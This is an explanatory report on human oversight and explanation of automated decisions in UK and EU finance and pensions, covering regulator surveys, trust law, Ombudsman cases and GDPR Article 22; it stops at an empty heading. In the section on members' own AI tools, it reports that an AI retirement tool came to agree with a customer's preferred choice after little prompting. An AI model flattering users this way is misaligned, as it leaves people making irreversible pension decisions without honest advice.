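# Human oversight and explanation of automated decisions in financial services and pensions

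## Which decisions about people's money and pensions are automated, and how far?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, using either fixed rules or a model that learned patterns from past cases. Lenders have scored loan applicants by computer for decades. Software now also helps determine what people pay for insurance, how they invest, and how much pension they receive and when. Human oversight means that a person can check and change such a decision, and explanation means that the person affected can learn the reasons for it. What oversight and explanation require in practice depends on what the software does and how much it leaves to people, which both differ considerably between banks, insurers and pension schemes.

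### Pensions and the people who run them

In the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions works out each person's state pension entitlement from a record of the years in which they paid or were credited with National Insurance contributions. The law fixes the pension age and the formula, so officials have little to decide beyond whether the record is right.

In a defined benefit pension, the employer promises an income set by a formula. A scheme might pay one-sixtieth of final salary for each year of service, so someone who leaves on £40,000 after 30 years gets £20,000 a year for life. If the scheme's investments fall short, the employer has to make up the difference. In a defined contribution pension, the worker and employer pay into a pot that is invested, and the member gets whatever it is worth, as cash, as withdrawals over time or as an annuity (a guaranteed income that an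 insurer sells in exchange for the pot). The member bears the investment risk and has to make most of the hard choices.

Many British workplace schemes operate under a trust. Their trustees, who are legally responsible for running the scheme in its members' interests, make the decisions that need judgement, such as whether a member is too ill to go on working or who should receive a lump sum after a death. They usually hire a scheme administrator, the firm or team that keeps the records, calculates benefits and pays them. So when an administrator's software gets a pension wrong, the trustees may have to answer for a system they neither built nor run. Other defined contribution pensions have no trustees. The saver has a contract with a provider, typically an insurer, which handles both the decisions and the administration.

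### What goes in, what comes out, and who gets hurt

Credit approval is the oldest of these uses, and researchers have studied it far more than any other. The lender's software takes in the application form, the applicant's borrowing record from a credit reference agency, and often their bank transactions. It produces a score, in effect an estimate of the chance that the applicant will fail to repay, and the lender sets a minimum score for approval. Some people who would have repaid are refused a loan they could have used, and some who are approved end up with debts they cannot repay.

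Insurers use similar automated systems to set prices. These systems estimate a customer's future claims from age, address, the car or house, past claims and sometimes driving data, and the insurer turns that estimate into a premium. The harm is usually a higher price, which is harder to notice than a refusal because few customers know what others pay.

Automated investment advice, or "robo-advice", recommends a portfolio based on a questionnaire about age, income, goals and tolerance for losses. It cannot account for anything the questionnaire leaves out. For example, someone with expensive credit-card debt should probably pay it off before buying shares, but the software cannot recommend this if the questionnaire doesn't cover debts.

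Pension software calculates a member's annual benefit by applying the scheme's rules to their dates of service and salary history. This involves no prediction, and there is one right answer if the records are correct and the rule is clear. Errors come from a missing year of service or a rule that a programmer misread, and they repeat every month, possibly for every member with the same history. A member may receive too little for years without knowing it, or receive too much and then face a demand to repay the excess.

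Pension schemes check transfers because fraudsters set up schemes of their own and persuade people to move their savings into them. Software can check the receiving scheme and the adviser against official registers and review the member's answers to questions about cold calls or free gifts. British regulations in force since November 2021 divide the warning signs into red flags, which end the member's statutory right to that transfer, and amber flags, which require the member to attend a guidance appointment first. If the checks miss a scam, the member can lose a lifetime's savings, usually for good, while a false alarm keeps a member in a scheme they had good reason to leave.

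For a withdrawal claim, the administrator needs proof of identity, age and bank details, and medical evidence if the member wants the money early because of illness. The outcome is payment, delay or refusal, and delay alone can seriously harm someone who is very ill. Fraud-detection software runs alongside all the other processes. It scores signs such as a login from a new device followed by a change of bank account, and holds the payment if the score is too high. Because fraud is rare, most of the people it stops are honest. If one withdrawal in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the software catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests, then out of 100,000 withdrawals it will flag 90 frauds and 999 honest members. About eleven flags in twelve are therefore false.

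### Fixed rules, learned models, language models and agents

A benefit calculator consists mostly of fixed rules that a programmer has translated from the scheme's rule book into code. The same inputs always give the same output, and an auditor can trace a mistake to a particular line.

In a learned model, a training program, rather than a person, writes the decision rule. A lender supplies a large file of past loans and their outcomes, and the program searches for a formula that would have predicted those outcomes. The Bank of England, the British central bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, asked 118 firms what kinds of model they used. The Bank's report, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that gradient boosting was by far the most common type, with 32% of use cases. Gradient boosting builds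 a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the earlier trees' error. The final score adds up contributions from all the trees, so no single line of code contains the reason for a refusal. Most firms know that this is a problem, and 81% of those using AI had at least one technique for explaining model outputs.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read a member's letter and draft the reply, but they do not reliably give the same answer twice. When the consultancy Aon compared human and AI advice on retirement, it gave the same AI tool identical information on different occasions and got different recommendations with different reasoning, according to *Pension firms find AI useful*, an article on the pensions industry platform mallowstreet. This makes it harder to review a decision afterwards, because running the case again may not reproduce it.

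An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which let it carry out a series of steps such as opening a file, querying a database, writing to the member and releasing the payment. An agent can use a fixed-rule calculator for the arithmetic and a learned model for the fraud score, so one pension payment may involve all four kinds of software. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, which examines AI's future in retail finance, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

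### How much is left to a person

The same type of software can be used with different amounts of human involvement, as an application for an £8,000 loan shows. With decision support, an underwriter reads the file and the model's score, then decides. With a human in the loop, the software may prepare the entire decision, but nothing takes effect until an underwriter approves it. One arrangement can be both, since "decision support" describes the software's job and "human in the loop" describes the person's. With a human on the loop, the software accepts and refuses applicants by itself, while a manager watches the approval rate and can halt the system if something looks wrong. In a solely automated decision, no person takes a meaningful part, as when the applicant receives a refusal that nobody at the lender has looked at.

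Software could handle a member's request to move £60,000 to a scheme with overseas investments in four ways. As decision support, it lists the warning signs and an administrator weighs them, perhaps after a telephone call. With a human in the loop, it proposes releasing or holding the money and an administrator confirms each case. With a human on the loop, it releases every transfer that shows no warning sign while a team leader monitors the totals. The decision is solely automated if the software detects the overseas investments, blocks the transfer and sends the letter without anyone considering whether there is an innocent explanation.

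A decision can have a human on the loop and still be solely automated for the person it concerns, because a manager who monitors thousands of results has not considered that person's case. European and British law each have their own definitions of a solely automated decision. Even when a human must approve a decision, the approval can provide very little oversight if the reviewer has only half a minute for it.

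A lender that finds a fault in its model can reopen earlier refusals, but a pension transferred to a fraudster probably can't be recovered. Monitoring the system as a whole, without reviewing each decision, therefore protects a loan applicant better than it protects a pension member who is transferring their savings.

### What British financial firms report

The most detailed evidence on how far firms have gone comes from the two regulators' fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. Among the responding firms, 86% were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022.

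Among the 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. They graded their agents by autonomy as follows.

| What the agent does | Share of firms | Roughly, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
| Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Acts with conditional autonomy: a person must approve certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Starts and carries out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

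The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm with several agents can appear in several rows. The last row is based on about two firms.

That 2% does not measure the share of firms that make solely automated decisions. An agent that rejects every claim with a missing document is acting "within predefined rules", and quite possibly nobody looks at the claim. Only the row on conditional autonomy mentions human approval. The question was also about agents, but the software that accepts or refuses most loans is an ordinary scoring model with a cut-off, a much older technology that these rows do not cover.

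Firms use agents mostly for internal work. Productivity and coding tools were the most common types, DIGIT reported, while 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned deployments. Some firms also used or planned to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, but no more than 9% did so for any one of these purposes. Firms seem to be holding agents back from the decisions that matter most to customers, at least for the coming year.

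The 2024 survey covered all AI use cases, and the Bank of England reported that 55% of them involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that they were designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous decisions. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of use cases. The 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms, so the two figures do not show whether autonomy has changed.

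Some firms doubt that human approval can remain the main safeguard. Participants in the discussions reported in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) thought that AI agents called the human in the loop into question, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. That would mean moving from human sign-off to live supervision, which depends on monitoring, and many firms are not equipped for it. In the autumn survey, 94% of firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems.

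Firms also know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), Wraight reported that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems and 77% of their own. In 2024 the regulators asked only about understanding in general, and 46% of firms described theirs as partial and 34% as complete. For third-party systems, 81% of respondents in 2026 relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. A firm that cannot inspect a system can give a rejected customer only the vendor's account of the decision. Third parties supplied 39% of all AI systems in 2026 and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier.

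In 2024 the regulators defined "material" by the exposure or number of customers a model covers, its weight in business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency and results. Wrongly refusing one member an ill-health pension would count for little under that definition, however serious the effect on the member. Wraight reported that firms rated 7% of systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16%, although the number of such systems had risen.

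### How far the figures can be trusted

The regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part, and warned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit comparison with earlier years. The rise from 75% to 86% could partly reflect who answered. Percentages of systems also largely reflect a few large institutions, because ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems in the survey, while almost half of the firms had ten or fewer.

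The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* shows how much estimates of AI adoption depend on the sample. A general business survey in early 2025 found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, while the regulators' most recent figure at the time was about 75%. Larger firms adopt AI far more often than small ones, and banks made up more than half of the regulators' 2024 sample.

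Estimates of autonomy differ even more. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cited a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. The two surveys very likely define autonomy differently. An agent that carries out actions within fixed limits is autonomous in a loose sense, but the British regulators put it two grades below their top one. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarised another global survey, in which only around 21% of firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage. Because definitions are so loose, a headline figure for "autonomous AI in finance" is of little use without the survey question.

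None of these surveys counts decisions or the people they affect. A count of systems would give a hundred tools for summarising meetings a hundred times the weight of one credit model, even if that model decided a million applications a year and the tools decided none. Surveys of AI may also leave out software that applies fixed rules. The regulators' 2024 definition of AI was the simulation of human intelligence by machines, and two firms could easily disagree about whether a benefit calculator from the 1990s qualifies. A survey of AI can therefore miss much of the software that makes decisions about people and include a lot that does not.

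### What is known about pension schemes

The evidence on pensions is thinner. The regulators' 2024 list of sectors included life insurers, which provide many defined contribution pensions, but no schemes run by trustees. The main figures come from surveys by the Society of Pension Professionals, a British trade body. Blows (2026) reported in *Working with AI* that 87% of pension firms in the 2025 survey used AI, but 77% used it in only 1–5% of their services. According to mallowstreet, every firm in the 2026 survey was using it. Actuarial Post's *Survey confirms widespread pensions industry take up of AI* lists the 2025 respondents as administrators, actuaries, consultants, investment advisers, lawyers and professional trustees. These are mostly firms that serve pension schemes. The 87% figure also makes no distinction between a law firm that uses AI to draft letters and an administrator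 that uses it to check claims.

The uses Blows described are modest. Cheryl Payne, chief risk officer at the trustee of HSBC's British pension scheme, said adoption was patchy and that the most common tasks were communications, minute-taking and document summaries. Jonathan Hawkins of the software supplier Bravura said master trusts (large defined contribution schemes that serve many employers) and big group personal pensions were ahead, using AI to process documents, sort members' queries and check data after a move between systems. Defined benefit schemes were more cautious, especially about actuarial calculations. None of these tasks looks like decision-making, though sorting queries comes close. If the software files an ill-health claim under general enquiries, the claim is delayed without anyone having decided to delay it.

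Pension trustees have only recently begun to pay attention to AI. In Aon's Global Pension Risk Survey for 2025/26, no respondent raised AI as a risk to their scheme. The consultancy has since launched a self-assessment of about 30 questions on how a scheme uses and governs AI. The Pensions Regulator, which supervises workplace schemes, issued guidance on AI in autumn 2026. Aon partner Paul McGlone responded that, in the firm's experience, no scheme could yet say it did everything the guidance suggests, according to Actuarial Post's *Responses to TPRs AI guidance*. Aon sells advice on using and governing AI, so it has some interest in finding schemes unprepared, but schemes are unlikely to be ready when no survey respondent named AI as a risk a year earlier.

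Members also use AI tools of their own. Stapleton's *AI will become 'significant part' of how members navigate retirement, Aon says* reports Aon research showing that only 8.6% of British adults received regulated financial advice in 2024, while 73% now use AI tools in daily life. A member who asks a chatbot whether to give up a defined benefit pension still makes the decision, but neither the trustees nor the administrator will know what influenced it. In Aon's comparison, the AI tool came to agree with the choice a customer already favoured after very little prompting, whereas the human adviser resisted much more.

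## Why should a decision about someone's retirement savings be explained and open to review?

Trustees have no access to what a chatbot has told a member, and members usually cannot see how their scheme's software reached a decision about them. There are several different arguments that a scheme owes its members an explanation and a person to appeal to. These arguments lead to different kinds of explanation, because an explanation that helps a member find an error may not help them plan their retirement.

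### How a small error grows

Suppose an employer pays 8% of a 30-year-old's salary into her defined contribution pot. Her salary rises from £27,000 to £30,000, but her pension record isn't updated. The software keeps paying in £2,160 a year, which is 8% of her old salary, instead of £2,400. She loses £240 a year, or £20 a month, in contributions.

Suppose that her salary then keeps pace with prices, her investments grow by 3% a year above inflation after charges, and she retires at 68. In today's money, the 38 missing payments would have grown to:

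£240 × (1.03³⁸ − 1) ÷ 0.03 ≈ £16,600

The payments come to 38 × £240 = £9,120, and the other £7,480 is lost investment growth. If investments grew by 5% a year, the total loss would be about £25,900.

If someone had noticed the error after a year, the employer could have corrected it for about £240. If someone corrects the salary when she is 40 but nobody makes up the shortfall from the first ten years, the gap is £2,750 at that point and grows to about £6,300 by the time she is 68.

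A saver is the person most likely to catch a mistake in her pension contributions, because she knows what she earns. A statement that gives only the value of her pot won't help, since she can't tell from the total that it is, say, £240 too small. If the statement also shows the salary and percentage used to calculate the payments, she can quickly spot the error. She then needs to reach someone who can correct the record.

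### What explanation and review are for

The example illustrates the most practical argument for explanation and review, which is that they help organisations correct mistakes. Organisations can't find all their mistakes by checking their own files, because the files themselves are often wrong. The person affected may know the missing fact, but can supply it only if they know what the organisation relied on, and it can change the outcome only if someone can reopen the decision.

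Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pensions Briefing* (2018) describes a case in which human decision-makers missed relevant evidence. After a Mr T died, his pension provider paid his death benefits to a relative. She had written in November 2013 to say that Mr T wanted her to have them instead of his wife. The provider never asked the wife, who could have told it about a court order from January 2013 making clear that he no longer had the mental capacity to change his nomination.

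This argument holds only if reviewers correct errors reasonably often and introduce fewer than they remove. Researchers have run experiments to test whether they do.

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a protection counts as a right if it serves a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, nothing else would protect that interest as well, and everyone could reasonably accept the burden it imposes. She bases the right to explanation on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to tell decision-makers what one needs, plan around their rules and hold them to account for mistakes. This interest matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. Opaque rules threaten it because people cannot plan around rules they have to guess at.

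Vredenburgh argues that hints of unfairness are a poor substitute for an explanation. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test used by employers who had rejected him. He could act on this because his father was a retired lawyer, who filed a discrimination complaint. Most people would not have known what to do with so little evidence.

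Vredenburgh has a fairly general explanation in mind. Decision-makers should give the relevant rule, the main reasons for it and what people usually have to do to satisfy it, and people should have access to free expert help. Decision-makers don't have to reconstruct how they reached each decision. This works well for planning, because a 57-year-old who hopes to retire at 60 needs to know how much the scheme deducts for early payment. It works less well for finding errors in records. The 30-year-old may know that her employer pays in 8% of her salary and still miss the mistake, because it is in the salary figure. A pension scheme therefore has to show members their own data as well as the rule.

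In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that, in most cases, people have no right to most kinds of explanation for an automated decision. They think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Their argument seriously challenges a rule covering every automated decision, but a narrower duty on pension schemes can be justified by features that most automated decisions lack.

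Lawyers make a separate argument based on due process, the American principle that a public agency must give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes something from them. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron argued that automation undermines both protections. Notice is of little use if the person can't tell whether a faulty algorithm, wrong facts or both produced the decision, and a hearing doesn't help much if the official in charge presumes that the computer is right. Programmers also alter the rules when they turn them into code, and neither the public nor the courts can review the changes. A later article, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), added that benefit systems often had no audit trail, so people had trouble finding out why they had lost their money.

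The constitutional principle binds governments, so it applies to a private pension scheme only by analogy. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) endorsed that analogy for automated scoring and argued that people should have a meaningful opportunity to challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorize them.

None of this does much for someone whose claim the scheme has correctly refused. Many people would still say the scheme owes her reasons, because giving reasons treats her as an adult who can understand and answer them. The Pensions Ombudsman, who decides complaints about British schemes, took a similar view in 2002, writing that not knowing the basis of an adverse decision "is itself an injustice". *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) discusses a related argument for human oversight, that a person can respond with empathy to circumstances that a rigid standard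 ignores. Its example is a teacher who talks to a failing student and discovers problems at home. Someone reviewing an ill-health claim could do the same, but only with enough time to read the file and talk to the member.

Finally, someone has to be answerable for the decision. Software cannot compensate anyone or be deterred by fear of blame, and Corrêa and colleagues give this as a reason for putting people in charge of it. In a pension scheme, the employer, the administrator, the software vendor and the trustees can each blame another. Naming one person who must justify the decision helps, provided that person could have changed it and is not just there to take the blame.

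### Why pensions are a stronger case than loans

A loan applicant refused by one bank can try another. Vredenburgh observes that personal explanations matter less when lenders use a variety of scoring models, since no single set of criteria then decides who gets a loan. A member of a defined benefit scheme has no such alternative, because no other scheme will pay that pension.

Most members did not choose their scheme. British employers enrol eligible workers automatically, and contributions go into a default fund unless the worker chooses another. Workers can opt out, but they usually lose the employer's contribution if they do. This arrangement is close to what Vredenburgh calls a non-voluntary institution, one whose benefits are too large for people to stay out.

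Many pension decisions are also hard or impossible to undo. A retired member generally cannot hand back an annuity. Burness Paull, a law firm, warns in its briefing *Death benefit cases for pension trustees focussing on what matters* that decisions about death benefits are difficult to unravel after payment. In the Pensions Ombudsman's *PO 17639*, a widow complained that nobody had told her terminally ill husband that the benefits for her and his estate would be considerably lower unless he took them before he died. The Ombudsman upheld her complaint against the trustees, but her husband could no longer make the choice.

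Errors can stay hidden for many years. Wedlake Bell's *Pensions Compass* describes a widow, Mrs P, whose pension from her late husband's scheme stopped in 2001 when she moved to Turkey. In 2014 a new administrator tried to trace her through the Department for Work and Pensions, but used the wrong date of birth. She died in 2020, and her executor contacted the scheme. By the time someone finds such an error, the employer may have closed, the administrator may have changed twice and the payslips are probably gone.

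Members often have to deal with these decisions when they are old or ill. A right to complain is less useful to someone who is 85 or having chemotherapy, so a scheme cannot leave all the checking to its members. Vredenburgh's proposal for free experts partly addresses this problem. It draws on a pilot programme in Indiana that automated welfare eligibility decisions. Claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate", and a state senator complained that they no longer had a caseworker they could call to ask which document or signature was missing.

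### What trustees owe, and what they may keep to themselves

English law imposes strict duties on people who manage other people's money. Pension trustees must put members' interests before their own, take reasonable care, and keep accounts that they can show to members. When the scheme rules give them discretion, they must use it for its proper purpose, consider relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones.

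The Court of Appeal applied that last duty in the Edge case, in which trustees had improved benefits for members still in service but not for pensioners. CMS Law-Now's *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman 1* (1999) reports that the court found no breach of trust. Members cannot insist on an increase, but they have a right to proper consideration of the matter, according to CMS Law-Now's *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman 3* (1999). Trustees who approve whatever a program recommends, without knowing what it took into account, would have trouble showing that they had considered the matter.

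Yet English law has traditionally let trustees withhold their reasons, which makes the right to proper consideration hard to enforce. Mr Justice Briggs (2008), in *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor*, traced the rule back more than 150 years. In 1851 Lord Truro held that if trustees say only that they have met, considered the matter and reached a conclusion, the court cannot find fault with it. He thought silence was often prudent, because the court could correct trustees who volunteered a bad reason. The Court of Appeal confirmed the rule in 1964 in the Londonderry case, where Lord Justice Salmon feared that giving reasons would "embitter family feelings" and make it hard to find trustees.

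These concerns make sense for a family trust whose unpaid trustees have to choose between cousins. They apply less well to a pension scheme, because members earned their benefits by working and many trustees are paid professionals. Judges applied the rule to pensions anyway. In *Wilson v Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc* (1995), Mr Justice Rattee upheld a pension trustee's refusal to give reasons for a decision about how much money to transfer, partly because the discretion was meant to minimise disputes and litigation. Withholding reasons does reduce disputes, but it discourages justified complaints as well as groundless ones.

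The courts have loosened the rule only slightly. In *Schmidt v Rosewood* (2003), the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, held that no beneficiary is entitled to trust documents as of right, but that a court may have to balance the interests of everyone concerned. Mondaq's *Beneficiaries' rights to trust information and trustees' duties of confidence* includes the passage. In 2008, Briggs asked whether modern expectations of openness had overtaken the old rule, but kept the rule. A member who is already suing over a decision has a better chance of seeing the documents, because relevance then matters much more than confidentiality.

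The Pensions Ombudsman has gone much further. In the 2002 case, Mr Allen had worked for the same business for more than 40 years and wanted to retire early on an unreduced pension. Retiring at 60 instead of 65 would have cost him just over £10,000 a year. His employer had left the corporate group before he completed 40 years with it, and the chairman of the trustee company told him this was "not a matter for discretion". The trustee also refused to show him the minutes.

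The Ombudsman found that the scheme's rules contained no 40-year requirement, only a general power to increase benefits, which the trustee usually used for people with 40 years' service. The trustee had treated this practice as binding. He ruled that this was maladministration, and that withholding the reasons and minutes was too, even though no law required the trustee to disclose them. He ordered the trustee to reconsider, give reasons and pay Mr Allen £150. A program with a 40-year threshold would repeat the mistake in every case, and a member who never saw the threshold could not argue that it should be flexible.

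Later decisions clarify what counts as a reason. Norton Rose Fulbright report a 2018 case in which a scheme administrator had listed all the relevant factors before refusing death benefits to a Dr G, the dead member's partner. The Ombudsman sent the case back because the administrator had not connected those factors to its conclusion. Reasons could be short, but they had to show which factors had carried weight and let the person judge whether there were grounds for a challenge. By that standard, a list of the data that went into a model does not explain the decision.

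The expectation is even higher for ill-health pensions. In a case described by the law firm Anthony Collins, the Deputy Ombudsman wanted NHS Pensions to give its full reasons in "plain and simple language", partly because the decision mattered so much to the individual.

The Ombudsman generally sends a flawed decision back to the trustees instead of replacing it, so they may still refuse a member's claim after the complaint succeeds. But a scheme that withholds its reasons risks a finding of maladministration, even where a court would not require it to give them. Data protection law adds statutory rights.

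### Objections

As John Zerilli and colleagues pointed out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), human deciders are opaque and biased too. Nobody can inspect an official's brain, and the reasons people give are sometimes rationalisations, so demanding full transparency only from software looks like a double standard. English trust law shows how little people have asked of human deciders.

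The objection counts against demanding a complete technical account of a model, but it doesn't show that members should receive no reasons. Vredenburgh's argument applies to human bureaucracies as much as to algorithms, and in 2002 the Ombudsman criticised human trustees for their silence. Holding human and automated decisions to the same standard is a sensible starting point. There are some grounds for being stricter with software, because a faulty program can affect every member with the same kind of record, whereas a prejudiced administrator affects only the cases they handle.

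Review also costs money and delays payment. If each check takes 20 minutes and a reviewer costs £30 an hour, checking 100,000 withdrawals a year costs £1 million, and members may pay for this through higher charges. Reviewing only the 1,089 withdrawals that the fraud software flagged in the earlier example would cost about £11,000, and the honest members whose withdrawals were flagged would get their money sooner, assuming the reviewers could recognise them. A scheme can also choose to check in advance only those payments it could not recover, such as transfers.

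Citron points out that the usual legal weighing of costs and benefits is flawed for automated decisions, because it compares the high fixed cost of working out what a system does with the benefit of correcting one decision at a time. No one would spend £50,000 to recover £240 a year for one member, but if the same fault affects 1,000 members, it costs them £240,000 a year.

A third worry is that a model simple enough to explain may be less accurate. This hardly matters for a benefit calculator, but it is a problem for fraud detection, where a complex model may catch more fraud. Vredenburgh would often let an organisation keep its complex model and explain it through a simpler set of rules, but accepts that such rules can be somewhat inaccurate and give people a false sense of understanding. Where the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or concerns an entitlement, Vredenburgh would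 rule out procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply. A pension is an entitlement, so a scheme should not refuse one based on a score that nobody can explain.

Disclosure may also encourage people to game the system. Vredenburgh replies that good explanations tell people what actually produces the desired result, so that they improve that rather than a proxy for it. This is convincing for someone trying to become a better credit risk, but not for a fraudster, who only wants to look honest. A scheme has good reason to keep its exact fraud thresholds secret, but it can still tell a member that it has stopped a payment and what evidence would release it, and give the reviewer access to the rest.

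### What the public thinks

A draft impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, says that 91% of UK adults worry about computers making important decisions without human input (*Update to automated decision making guidance*, 2026). But the survey the ICO cites, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), does not show this.

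The 91% comes from telephone interviews with 200 people who made very little use of digital technology. They qualified by saying, for example, that they didn't tend to use email or didn't feel comfortable with online banking, and about half were 75 or older. The main sample of 4,947 adults answered online and picked the greatest risks from a list. DSIT's report gives no figure from that sample for decisions made without human input.

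Concern was clearly widespread in the telephone group, since the margin of error for a 91% result among 200 people is about four percentage points. But most of these respondents were also concerned about other risks, including companies selling data for profit (93%), poor security (92%) and environmental harm (70%). The 91% is therefore weak evidence of how much human input matters to them compared with other things.

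NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)*, a late 2024 survey of a randomly recruited panel, is a better guide to the general public's views. It found that 31% of adults preferred humans to make and explain decisions, and that this preference increased with age. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 31% and 91% does not measure a difference in opinion.

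A survey of this kind cannot show that human review makes decisions more accurate, or that members would accept higher charges and slower payments to get it. The telephone interviews are still relevant to pension schemes, which have many members over 75. People who avoid email and online banking are unlikely to challenge a decision through a web portal, so a scheme that offers no other route will probably not hear from them.

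## What rights do European and British law give a person judged by a machine?

The Pensions Ombudsman expects a scheme to give reasons for a decision, whether a person or a program made it. Rights that apply specifically to automated decisions come from data protection law. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides these rights and has covered almost every organisation that handles personal data since May 2018. Britain kept its own copy, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU, and has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. The main duties that the EU's AI Act places on lenders, insurers and benefit agencies do not apply until December 2027.

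### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this banned such decisions or only let people object to them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, settled the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. It held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected never invokes it. This helps pension members who are too ill to complain, although someone still has to notice the breach.

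The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU reads the word broadly, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Refusing a pension, stopping one or blocking a transfer would almost certainly count. It is less clear whether the routine output of a benefit calculator does. Article 22 covers automated processing in general, but recital 71 of the preamble describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, such as their health, finances or reliability. Multiplying salary by years of service does not evaluate the member in this way. A cautious scheme would still treat the result as a decision, since it fixes what the member receives.

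A decision can count as solely automated even if a person handles it. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection regulators wrote that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. Article 22 therefore still applies when an administrator clicks "approve" on every refusal the system issues.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as the loss of a benefit. The refusal of a loan can be similarly significant even though nobody has a legal right to borrow. It is less clear when a delay becomes significant. An overnight hold on a withdrawal for a fraud check probably isn't significant, but a two-month hold when the member is dying surely is. Favourable decisions can count too, because awarding a pension also changes a person's rights.

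Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, if a law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The contract exception fits a personal pension from an insurer better than a scheme run under a trust, because members and trustees often have no contract with each other. Consent must be freely given, which a scheme will have trouble showing if it pays only members who agree to solely automated decisions.

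The rule is stricter for the GDPR's special categories of data, which include information about health, ethnic origin, religion and trade union membership. A solely automated decision can rely on such data only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law. A pension scheme may well hold a member's medical file under another of the GDPR's grounds for handling health data, such as the one for employment and social protection law, but that ground does not necessarily allow the scheme's software to decide a claim alone.

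When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU held that these safeguards must include the same three rights.

Organisations also have to tell people that automated decision-making exists and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. They must do this when they collect the data, and again if the person asks under the right of access in Article 15. The first notice can only be general, because nothing has been decided yet. After refusing an application, an organisation can explain what happened in that person's case, but for years it was unclear whether it had to. Only recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation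 of a particular decision, and recitals are not binding.

### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies businesses with credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the case only as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to erase entries she said were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

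OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so the score alone significantly affected the applicant, OQ. The judges were also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached it. Scoring of this kind is therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU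 left the German court to decide whether a German statute on credit scoring provided one.

A pension scheme could easily have a similar arrangement. Its trustees might buy a "fitness for work" score from a medical assessment company and refuse almost every ill-health claim that scores below 50. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the company's score would be the decision, even if the trustees met every month to confirm the results. The member could then ask the company how it reached the score, which is useful if the scheme does not know. This assumes that the company is responsible for the scoring in its own right, as SCHUFA was. If it only processes data on the trustees' instructions, the trustees remain responsible and must get the explanation from the company. No court has yet applied SCHUFA to a pension in this way.

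The judgment also leaves open how heavily a decision-maker must rely on a score. Relying on it in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, but the CJEU set no percentage. If trustees overrule a third of the low scores after reading the medical evidence, the score is probably only decision support. Trustees could support that argument by recording how often they depart from the score.

### What an explanation must contain

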